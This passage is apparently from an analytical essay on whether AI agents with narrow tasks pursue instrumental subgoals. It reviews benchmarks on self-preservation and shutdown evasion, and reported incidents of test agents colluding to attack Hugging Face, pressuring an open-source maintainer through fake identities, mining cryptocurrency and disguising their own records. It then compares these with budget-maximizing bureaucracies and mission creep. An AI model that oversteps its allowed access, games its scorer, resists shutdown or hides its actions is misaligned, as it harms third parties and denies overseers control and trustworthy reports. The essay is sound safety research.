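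Researchers can also vary a model's training. In 2025, He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, copying oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, deception, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons.

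Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied this benchmark to 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. The model learned from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained the relevant kind of instrumental reasoning.

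| Point in training | Scenarios with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behavior rises early in reinforcement learning and later falls below its starting level. The evidence for the fall is stronger. The same scenarios differed significantly before and after, and the rate in a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. The early rise is doubtful because most of the increase came from the preference training, before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is only six scenarios above the level at step 50. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the responses at that peak.

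Even the fall could be an artifact of the researchers' decision to cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). If the later versions used more of that space for preliminary reasoning, more of their responses would have ended before reaching a plan, and the judge would have found less to object to.

This study used the same scenarios throughout and varied only the training. The models had no tools, so the results concern what they wrote about imaginary situations. Some prompts also invite objectionable answers. In one, a model organising a climate conference has to explain how it would deal with influential sceptics, including any steps that people might not notice.

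Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured something different when they found that reinforcement learning made models game their tasks more often, so their finding may not conflict with this result. When a program checks only the final answer, training can reward any method that passes the check, including exploiting a loophole. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, such training gives little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Reinforcement learning might therefore make a model more inclined to exploit loopholes within a task and less inclined to write about escaping human control. For an agent with a command line, the tendency to exploit loopholes could matter more, because a timer that stops the task can also keep the agent from reaching a correct answer.

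### Other explanations of the same behavior

An agent that disables a shutdown control may be pursuing an instrumental subgoal. It may also be role-playing, responding to a test, repeating behavior learned in training, or following what it takes to be its instructions.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) varies only the role a model plays. The model reads the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, then recommends which one to use. It does this once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The researchers count it as self-preservation if the model favours the current system in the first role and the replacement in the second. More than half of the 23 models did this in over 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 percent.

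These results look more like loyalty to a role than an instrumental subgoal, so "self-preservation" may be the wrong name for them. The replacement isn't in use yet, so it has no position to preserve, and a model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would get the highest possible score. The model also has no further task that its survival would help to complete. If the models had worked out that survival was useful, one would expect more reasoning to strengthen the effect, but it reduced it. The rate for one model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 70 percent with little reasoning to 38 percent with a lot.

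Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to limit role-play by using ordinary office tasks without a fictional character. This probably helps, but they acknowledge that role-play may be fundamental to how language models work, in which case no prompt could remove it.

Awareness of being tested could distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual, and one that suspects a puzzle may think the solution is to get around the obstacle. *Instrumental Choices* reports that the model clearly mentioned being tested in 11 of 1,680 runs. It avoided the shortcut in ten of these, but in the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered that it might be in a test of its security and took the shortcut anyway. Chin describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which models could blackmail a fictional executive to prevent their own replacement. Claude resorted to blackmail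 much more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real. If that pattern is general, tests understate the problem. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the small number of explicit cases is only mildly reassuring.

Reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns reward in training without doing what the developers intended, is harder to separate from instrumental reasoning. Palisade's researchers suggested that training on maths and code may teach models to work around obstacles, because it rewards only the final answer. An agent with that habit might take another team's credits without working out that they would help. Comparing useful and useless shortcuts rules out a habit of taking whatever is available, but not a habit of removing obstacles.

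The transcripts give some support to the instrumental reading. In a review that relied on other AI models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts toward the task, while the other three seem to have been scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut to the task in its ordinary messages. Still, a model's account of its reasons may not reflect what caused it to act.

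Obedience to the task instruction is the simplest explanation, but it can't fully explain the results in *Instrumental Choices*, because most of the forbidden shortcuts also broke instructions. In 69 of the 83 cases, before acting, the agent had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. Agents may treat the task as the main instruction and the policy as a detail, which would fit the effect of the reminder in the Gemini follow-up.

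But obedience is only partly a rival to the instrumental explanation. An agent that adopts its user's goal has a final goal in the relevant sense, and can derive subgoals from it as readily as from a goal of its own. Obedience does change how long those subgoals last. If the goal comes from the prompt, the agent's reason to keep a machine running should disappear when the analyses are finished, and the user can remove it sooner by changing the instruction.

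## Incidents in which agents exceeded a narrow task

In the experiments on language-model agents, researchers built the budgets, bank accounts and shutdown timers. In July 2026, by contrast, agents working on narrow test tasks acted against real companies and people. These incidents show how agents can behave when nobody has planted a shortcut for them to find, but the causes are harder to establish because nobody held other conditions constant.

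### A hacking test and its scorer

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can exploit a known weakness in software. The agent proves success by retrieving a *flag*, an arbitrary piece of data, from the target system. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started experiments that gave such tasks to tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work without contact with the other agents or the internet.

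Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

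OpenAI describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. They did conflict with what the task designers intended, but the agents' behavior is easier to explain if their final goal was to get a passing score. That goal is also narrow, since each agent needed to pass only one task.

Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. The weakness they were supposed to exploit didn't allow an attack, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended. These agents were in the same position as those in the blocked version of *Instrumental Choices*, where shortcuts were most common.

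But this explains only the cheating, and the agents didn't need Hugging Face for that. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, says the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They believed the scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't rely on the cheat and wanted to know how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning this, rather than stealing answers, seems to have been the main motive for the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The later account is probably more reliable because it draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score.

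As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, they couldn't be certain that they had succeeded, and this uncertainty led them into a project far larger than any of their tasks. The incident is good evidence that a narrow goal can produce extensive information gathering. It also shows that an agent may do a lot of work to overcome an obstacle that it mistakenly believes exists.

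Some of the behavior is hard to explain as agents trying to raise their own scores. To get information for the others, several agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Those that thought they had already disqualified themselves had little left to lose, and a general way of fooling the scorer might have rescued them too. Alternatively, the agents may have come to treat the joint project as their task, which would mean their goal broadened during the run.

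Many agents also received their work from another agent. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Following a request may explain these agents' behavior as much as reasoning from a goal does. However, agents could refuse. A passage quoted in an online discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Others joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

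OpenAI had tried to restrict the agents to a small set of means, but they were able to do much more than they were allowed to. Effective isolation would have protected Hugging Face and prevented the joint project. It probably wouldn't have stopped the cheating, since agents with impossible tasks were already looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.

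### An open internet connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar case on July 28. Its agents had to solve a *cyber range*, a simulated network where the task might be to find a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking (*Incident Report*, 2026). These agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything to reach the outside world.

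In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded.

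Unlike most incident reports, AISI's includes the number of uneventful runs. The figures below follow from its totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21 percent of its runs. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often it tends to take them, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. Still, models with the same task and similar access behaved very differently, as they did in Palisade's chess experiment, so open access, though necessary for these actions, was far from enough to produce them.

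AISI concludes that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which recalls Minsky's warning about servants that choose their own means. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the intended scope to solve the range. But in others it exceeded the scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. That belief therefore can't fully explain the behavior, although even an agent with the right instructions may not have been confident of success.

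The agent may also have misunderstood where the task ended. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that, because of some coincidences, Mythos 5 mistook two unrelated developers and their projects for part of the exercise. The final version of its malicious code would have worked only inside the range, because it relied on an address there. This is consistent with the agent trying to reach the simulated target through the developers. AISI says the evidence is mixed on when the agent knew it was acting in the real world.

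This uncertainty hardly affects whether the behavior should be traced to the agent's goal or to its choice of means, because the agent had a narrow goal and sought access through whatever it thought was connected to its target. But the uncertainty does affect what might have deterred the agent, since an aversion to deceiving people gives little protection if the agent thinks the people are fictional.

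The agents needed the internet only to download tools, so a connection restricted to such downloads would have kept them away from outsiders. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. These controls would prevent contact with outsiders, but agents could still search for unintended routes inside the range. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outside targets alone. Reminders reduced shortcuts in the small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, so an explicit rule might have helped, but a rule works only if the agent realizes it applies.

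### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A third case looks more like a grab for resources than the other two, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team about its coding agent ROME, describes how a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. It then noticed that the alerts coincided with times when an agent was running code, and found from the logs that the agent had started the relevant steps. The agent had opened a connection that could give an outside computer remote access, and had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

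Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with warnings about "convergent instrumental goals". But according to the paper, the agent was neither asked to take these actions nor needed to take them for its tasks. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects", which is confusing, because an agent doesn't pursue a side effect as a means to anything. A coding agent that has to pass software tests has no obvious use for cryptocurrency, and nothing in the paper suggests that mining improved the agent's chance of success. The paper doesn't identify the task, give the number of affected runs or quote the logs, so outsiders can't check whether mining helped.

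*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, an online post, claims that the agent decided money would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that the paper mentions no such motive. One pointed out that the incident appears in the paper's section on assembling training data, so the agent may have been another model generating examples for ROME. A social media statement attributed to Alibaba, also shared in the discussion, says that a model investigating unusual processor use had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. According to the statement, this all happened inside an isolated sandbox, but the paper says that the behavior went beyond the intended sandbox.

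If the statement is accurate, the miner was a misguided attempt to help with the assigned task, not to obtain money. If the paper is accurate, the agent did acquire resources, but nobody has shown that it did so to further a goal. Neither account is good evidence for the means hypothesis, beyond showing that the agent had to be able to run the mining software.

Tighter network limits could have prevented the outside connection and would probably have made real mining unprofitable, since a miner has to communicate with a network to earn anything. An agent might still have run the mining software, though. The team instead created training examples in which an agent completes tasks safely despite opportunities to do otherwise. They tried to change which actions the agent chooses without restricting the actions available to it.

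### Information, resources and survival

The three cases involve different instrumental subgoals, and not all of the behavior clearly involves one.

| | Hugging Face | AISI | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Exploit one program and retrieve a flag | Solve a simulated network | Unknown |
| Information gathering | Extensive, mainly about the scorer | Research on a project's maintainers | Probes of an internal network |
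| Resource acquisition | Access to computer systems, help from other agents | Online accounts | Processors, if the paper is accurate |
| Did it serve the task? | Only on a false belief about the scorer | Apparently, as the agent understood the task | No known connection |
| Effect of tighter limits on means | Less harm, but cheating likely to continue | No contact with outsiders, but other unintended routes still possible | No outside connection, but perhaps still misuse of processors |

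Information gathering is the subgoal with the best support. The agents at OpenAI had a specific question about the scorer, and their messages and reasoning connect that question to the attack. Most of the resources in the first two cases were temporary means of access that would be of little use after the test. This partly fits the ends hypothesis, because the subgoals, though far from small, would end with the task.

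None of the main findings in the three cases is about an agent resisting shutdown. AISI stopped its evaluation within about an hour of the alert and reports that no agent attacked its systems. But some agents tried to protect their plans. The agents at OpenAI researched how to alter their own records, and the agent at AISI edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged its code. Hiding a plan is different from self-preservation, but it can serve the same purpose, because people who discover a plan are likely to stop the agent carrying it out.

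Agents in both incidents also left work for others to continue. At OpenAI, the coordinator had the same task as the agent that had set up the message board, and took over from it. An agent that expects others to finish its work has less reason than the lone coffee robot to keep itself running, but it may have more reason to preserve its notes, accounts and access. Looking only for resistance to shutdown could therefore miss the kind of persistence that matters in a large group of agents.

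### What incident reports leave out

People report incidents because they are striking, so the reports are weak evidence of how common the behavior is. If an agent attacks an outside system in one of every 10,000 runs, a developer that starts 30,000 independent runs has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack. A developer that starts 100 runs has a 1 percent chance, even if their agents are equally safe.

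Agents don't always act independently. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 6 percent of the agents in OpenAI's experiments joined the message board and at most 3.5 percent joined the attack. Yet by the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. One agent's discovery had become an option that hundreds of others knew about. The low overall share may therefore be a poor guide to what the rest would have done if they had found the board. But the agents that found it usually had impossible tasks, which gave them an unusual reason to cheat.

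A larger problem for comparing ends with means is that developers give most agents narrow tasks, so most incidents will involve narrow tasks whichever hypothesis is right. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI show that an agent with a narrow task can still go beyond its intended means. They can't show whether broader tasks would have made such behavior more frequent or more severe, because there is no comparison group of agents with broad tasks.

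Detection also affects which subgoals become public. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and Alibaba's firewall flagged unusual traffic. An agent that used more of its own organization's computers than it needed might never have set off an alarm. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

Collections of incidents add their own errors. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary. The entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident refers to an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot's influence on a person's delusions. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often agents seek resources should read the original accounts first.

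Much of the evidence also comes from the organizations responsible for the agents. OpenAI (2026) claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. It may well be right, but the outside investigators didn't set out to verify the report's claims. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their text. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions were influenced by wanting developers to remain willing to invite investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

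There was also too much material for Wijk and colleagues to analyze themselves in their six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. The transcripts are the best evidence of why the agents under study acted as they did, but some of those agents were trying to make them misleading. About 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised, although only on a small scale.

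The investigation also left out the earlier incidents in training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI traced the behavior back more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If training had rewarded these breakouts, the later agents might have been acting partly out of habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR proposed that outside researchers examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

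## Government bureaus and charities with narrow mandates

Economists and sociologists studied organizations that outgrow their purpose long before anyone worried about AI agents taking extra servers. An agency created to inspect bridges may, decades later, have far more money and several other duties. If organizations with narrow mandates regularly grow this way, that seems to support the means hypothesis. But the people who work in them also have their own goals, which may explain the growth better than the mandates do.

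### Why a bureau might maximize its budget

The best-known theory is by the economist William Niskanen. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) describes a bureau whose sponsor, such as a legislature, pays it a lump sum to provide a set amount of some service. The head of the bureau tries to make the lump sum as large as possible. Niskanen developed the theory in a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), the book begins with passive sponsors and later lets them act in their own interest too.

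Niskanen lists several things an official might want, including a higher salary, a good reputation, power, jobs to hand out, and a bureau that is easy to run. He contends that a bigger budget helps with all of them. Budget maximization should therefore be a good approximation of how officials behave, even those who care little about money and want to serve the public. This argument has the same form as the instrumental convergence thesis, but the final goals are the officials' own, and most of those goals have nothing to do with the bureau's mandate.

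Suppose a bureau inspects bridges, and the most its sponsor would pay for *Q* inspections is 100*Q* − *Q*². The first inspections are worth nearly 100 each, and later ones are worth less because the bureau inspects the most important bridges first. Each inspection costs the bureau 60. The sponsor's gain after costs is 40*Q* − *Q*², which is highest at 20 inspections. These are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, so the sponsor could gain 400.

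The bureau instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 40 inspections for 2,400. That is exactly what they cost to carry out and exactly what they are worth to the sponsor, so the sponsor gains nothing. Any more inspections would cost more than the sponsor would pay. The last 20 cost 1,200 but are worth only 800, and this loss of 400 cancels the 400 that the sponsor could have gained from the first 20.

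The sponsor accepts because it can't see what inspections cost. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau in this model exaggerates the cost of any smaller amount. If the sponsor asks for 20 inspections, the bureau can claim that they would cost 1,600, which leaves the sponsor no better off than with 40.

### Officials who want something else

Miller and Moe call Niskanen's book the most influential work to argue that bureaucracy makes government grow too large. Its critics mostly accepted that officials have interests of their own, but disputed that a bigger budget best serves those interests.

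In 1974, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that managers benefit from the discretionary surplus, which is the budget minus the lowest possible cost of the service, because they can spend it as they like. In the bridge example, an official who maximizes this surplus offers 20 inspections for 1,600 and has 400 left for extra staff or better offices. The sponsor still gains nothing, but the bureau does no more inspections than it should.

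The table compares these two kinds of official with a third, who wants to carry out as many inspections as possible. It also shows what each would do if an inspection cost only 40.

| What the official maximizes | Each inspection costs 60 | Each inspection costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 40 inspections, nothing left over | 50 inspections, 500 left over |
| Discretionary surplus | 20 inspections, 400 left over | 30 inspections, 900 left over |
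| Number of inspections | 40 inspections, nothing left over | 60 inspections, nothing left over |

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, raised a different objection in 1991. Much of a large budget may go to contractors or grant recipients, so senior officials gain little from it. They would rather do interesting policy work in a small unit close to ministers, and they may hand routine work and its budget to someone else. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping.

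In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads often prefer autonomy to money. They want tasks that no rival agency shares and few outsiders interfere with. One of his examples is J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years, although the work would have brought in more money.

These critics argue that bigger budgets may be useful but not worth pursuing, which is much the same point Gallow makes about becoming a billionaire. Wilson's account weakens Niskanen's version of instrumental convergence more than the general idea, because freedom from interference is also useful for many different goals.

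### Tests of the model

Niskanen suggested comparing bureaus with private firms that provide a similar service, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies. He admitted that such tests would be difficult, partly because a bureau with potential competitors may behave differently from one without any.

The growth of government over the last century isn't a good test of whether officials drive up budgets, because voters who want more public services can make budgets grow even if officials have no influence over them. Kiewiet notes in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* that many early observers attributed the growth to rising affluence and a desire for social progress.

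Niskanen's model makes the more specific prediction that spending on a service falls when the service becomes more expensive. If the cost of a bridge inspection rises from 60 to 70, the bureau in the example can offer at most 30 inspections, and its budget falls from 2,400 to 2,100. Published estimates of the demand for public services generally don't fit this prediction.

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals of the model and evidence about it, including Kiewiet's chapter. Research from that period gave the model only partial support. Officials do tend to ask for larger budgets, but their pay and promotion seem to depend only weakly on whether they get them. This weakens Niskanen's explanation more than his prediction, since officials might ask for more money because they believe in the work.

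Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) reports that senior executives in the US government tended to prefer less spending than the general public did, even in their own departments' areas of responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with a general desire for larger budgets. However, an official who says in a survey that the government spends enough may still ask for more money when the department prepares its budget request.

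Dollery and Hamburger (1995) applied the two rival models to Australian federal budgets from 1982 to 1992 in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*. They remarked that economists had done comparatively little to test such theories against data. In *Пересмотр* (1996), a Russian translation of his later reassessment, Niskanen himself called the approach in his book clearly incomplete.

Overall, the evidence doesn't support the claim that bureaus maximize their budgets, though it is compatible with a weaker tendency to seek more money.

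### A charity that achieved its goal

An organization can expand by taking on new purposes as well as by increasing its budget. In *mission creep*, it gradually adds tasks beyond its original mandate. In *goal succession*, it adopts a new goal after reaching the old one or giving up on it.

The standard example of goal succession is the American charity now called the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. It raised money through small gifts from millions of people and had 3,100 local chapters. According to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, by 1954 it received nearly half of all donations to health charities in the United States, though polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer.

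Most of this early growth served the mandate. The foundation paid for patients' care and for research on viruses, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. According to the March of Dimes' own history, 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in the vaccine's field trial in 1954. A much smaller charity could hardly have organized a trial that large. In April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine was safe and effective.

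*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the foundation's leaders had prepared for this moment. In 1951 its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He recruited Melvin Glasser to think about the foundation's future. Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and the foundation's volunteers, and drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people in every region and social class, so that the foundation could keep raising small gifts from many people.

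The leaders rejected problems of old age partly because they thought these wouldn't interest the chapters. They worried that too little was known about mental health to give volunteers meaningful work. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025), a history based on the charity's archives, reports that they also considered the common cold, dental health and juvenile delinquency. Glasser wrote to O'Connor in 1954 that a successful program needed "fantasy hope", meaning a promise that research might solve the problem, however far in the future.

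In July 1958 O'Connor announced a program that included birth defects, arthritis, viral diseases and continued work on polio. He described the organization as a "flexible force" that could meet new health problems as they arose.

This is nearly the reverse of an instrumental subgoal, because the foundation's leaders already had the means and looked for a goal that suited those means. If ending polio had been their only final goal, they would have had little reason to keep the organization going after they had finished vaccinating people and paid for existing patients' care.

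One could reply that their final goal had always been broader, and that polio was only the first disease they meant to fight. O'Connor said it would be a "criminal disservice" to the American people to close an organization with so much talent and experience. On this view, keeping the foundation open was an instrumental subgoal of improving public health, and the criteria about donations and volunteers were sensible because research costs money. The reply is plausible, but it makes the foundation an example of a broad goal, so it does not support the means hypothesis.

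The foundation's treatment of polio patients suggests that its old mandate had lost priority. Donations fell after 1955, and by 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. In 1960 O'Connor ended the program that paid for patients' care, despite an earlier pledge to continue it, while the foundation went on with its new research. Lack of money forced some cut, so this doesn't prove that he cared more about the organization than about its original beneficiaries, but it is a good example of expansion that replaces a mandate instead of serving it.

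The expansion also didn't bring in more money. Donations declined for ten years and didn't return to their 1954 level until the 1980s. In 1964 O'Connor handed the arthritis program over to a separate charity, and the following year, after the foundation had narrowed its mission to birth defects, donations rose for the first time in a decade. Leaders who only wanted the foundation to be as large as possible would probably have chosen differently in 1958 if they had known this.

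The sociologist David Sills wrote the classic study of the foundation, *The Volunteers* (1957). Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* credits the book with raising still-relevant issues about what happens to volunteers' energy once their job is done. But Sills published it a year before the new program began, so he could study why the volunteers were loyal but not how they responded to it. According to Dron, the foundation itself had commissioned his research.

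### The World Bank's growing list of tasks

The Bretton Woods conference created the World Bank in 1944 to finance reconstruction after the war and then development in poor countries, a task it has never finished. At first the Bank lent mainly for roads, ports, power plants and similar projects. By 2001 its work also included education, the environment, judicial reform, AIDS and the reconstruction of the Balkans.

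Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, criticized this expansion in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001). She explains that the Bank justified new social goals by describing them as inputs to development. For example, it argued for educating girls in Pakistan because it would bring the highest economic returns. Such an argument turns a new goal into an instrumental subgoal of the old one, so the Bank could keep adding tasks without admitting that its mandate had changed.

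Failed projects also led the Bank to take on new tasks. In 1973 the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, called for an end to extreme poverty by the end of the century. Many of the rural projects that followed did badly, especially in Africa. Einhorn writes that studies of these failures led to more ambitious conclusions, such as the need for strong government institutions, and the Bank then took on some of that work. Rueger, in *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster*, likewise links the growth of the Bank's mission to what it learned in carrying out the original one.

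This is closer to instrumental convergence than the polio case is. If a power plant is useless without an honest regulator, lending for better regulation serves the mandate. But Einhorn objects that the list of inputs grew to include nearly everything a developed country has, so it no longer explained how a country develops.

We can ask whether the Bank would drop each added task if the task stopped helping development. Einhorn says every program has supporters who resist change, which suggests that some tasks outlast their usefulness. She thinks many of the tasks would be better left to other organizations. For example, lawyers and judges could run judicial reform.

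Some of this expansion began outside the Bank's leadership. Governments asked for help with emergencies, and campaigners pressed the Bank to consider the environment and poor people's views. Carnegie Endowment (1999) attributes the growing number of goals to disagreement about the Bank's basic mission and to weaknesses in its governance. CSIS's *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less* also mentions shareholders' changing priorities and describes mission creep as endemic to all international institutions. When owners disagree about what an organization is for, adding a task may be easier than choosing between tasks. An AI system with one clearly specified goal wouldn't have this problem, though one serving many users with conflicting wishes might.

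The case is a poor test of what narrow goals do, because "development" is about as broad as a mandate can be and has no clear end. The Bank's means are flexible too, since its loans can carry policy conditions on almost any subject.

### Same mandate, different powers

One could separate the effects of ends and means by comparing bureaus that have the same mandate but different powers. For example, two agencies might both have to inspect bridges, but only one may also charge fees, train engineers and buy land. If their officials have similar pay and career prospects, the means hypothesis predicts that the agency with wider powers will expand more.

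Neither case provides such a comparison. The polio foundation was free to choose a new purpose, but no similar charity had to close when the vaccine succeeded. The Carnegie Endowment writes that many differences between the World Bank and its sister organization, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), have little to do with changes in their environment. It emphasizes the Bank's size, complexity and relative independence, which give its managers room to act inconsistently with their strategy. This fits the idea that freedom of action matters, but the IMF also has a different mandate, so we can't attribute the contrast to the Bank's powers alone.

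In Niskanen's model, one can change a bureau's powers while keeping its goal the same. Suppose the bridge bureau can no longer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and must instead quote a price per inspection and let the sponsor decide how many to buy. At a price of 60, the sponsor buys 20 inspections, for a budget of 1,200. At 70, it buys 15, for a budget of 1,050. The head of the bureau still wants the largest possible budget, but now gets it by charging the true cost and doing the efficient number of inspections. Removing one option halves the budget, which fits the means hypothesis, at least within the model.

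Wider powers can also have the opposite effect. If the law lets a road agency inspect bridges too, and it offers 20 inspections for 1,200, the sponsor gains 400 and will turn down the bridge bureau's offer of 40 for 2,400. Niskanen wanted to let bureaus compete like this. He complained that limits on creating new bureaus, and on new services from old ones, reduced competition and raised budgets. According to his theory, narrow and exclusive powers can help a bureau grow, and an agency's gains from wide powers depend on whether its rivals have them too.

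### Salaries, careers and beliefs

The main weakness of the human analogy is that officials care about more than their mandate. They want to keep their salaries, get promoted and protect their colleagues' jobs, and their careers last much longer than most projects. A bureau with a narrow mandate is therefore staffed by people with broad and lasting goals, and its growth may be evidence that instrumental subgoals come from broad goals.

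An official's behavior often doesn't show why they want money. When an inspection costs 60, an official who wants the largest budget and one who wants the most inspections both choose 40 inspections. The first may be seeking a promotion, while the second wants money only to serve the mandate. Their behavior differs only when an inspection costs 40. The first then stops at 50 inspections and wastes 500, while the second carries out 60 and wastes nothing. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to know the lowest possible cost, and Niskanen warns that a wasteful bureau has no incentive to find out or reveal that cost.

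People who spend years fighting a disease or inspecting bridges tend to think the work is important, and they may sincerely want more of it than the public does. In that case, they request money as a means of fulfilling the mandate as they themselves interpret it.

One of Niskanen's proposals could serve as an experiment. He suggested paying the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff less as its budget rises, for a given output. This would change the officials' personal incentives but not their mandate or powers. If they then asked for less money, that would suggest they had wanted it largely for themselves. If they kept asking for more despite losing pay, the mandate, or their beliefs about it, would be the better explanation.

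## Services with limited time and compute

Officials usually have careers that outlast any one project, but developers can start an AI system for a single task and delete it afterward. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that such systems could together do everything people want from advanced AI. He calls this model *Comprehensive AI Services*.

### Drexler's proposal

In an online summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded time and resources. Translating a document and driving someone to an address are both services. If people want something that no existing service can do, a service that develops other services can build a new one. The collection of services could eventually cover every task, including AI research, although no single system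 in it would. Some services may be agents, such as a program that drives a car, but Drexler treats agents as one product among many. He sees little practical reason to build a general agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

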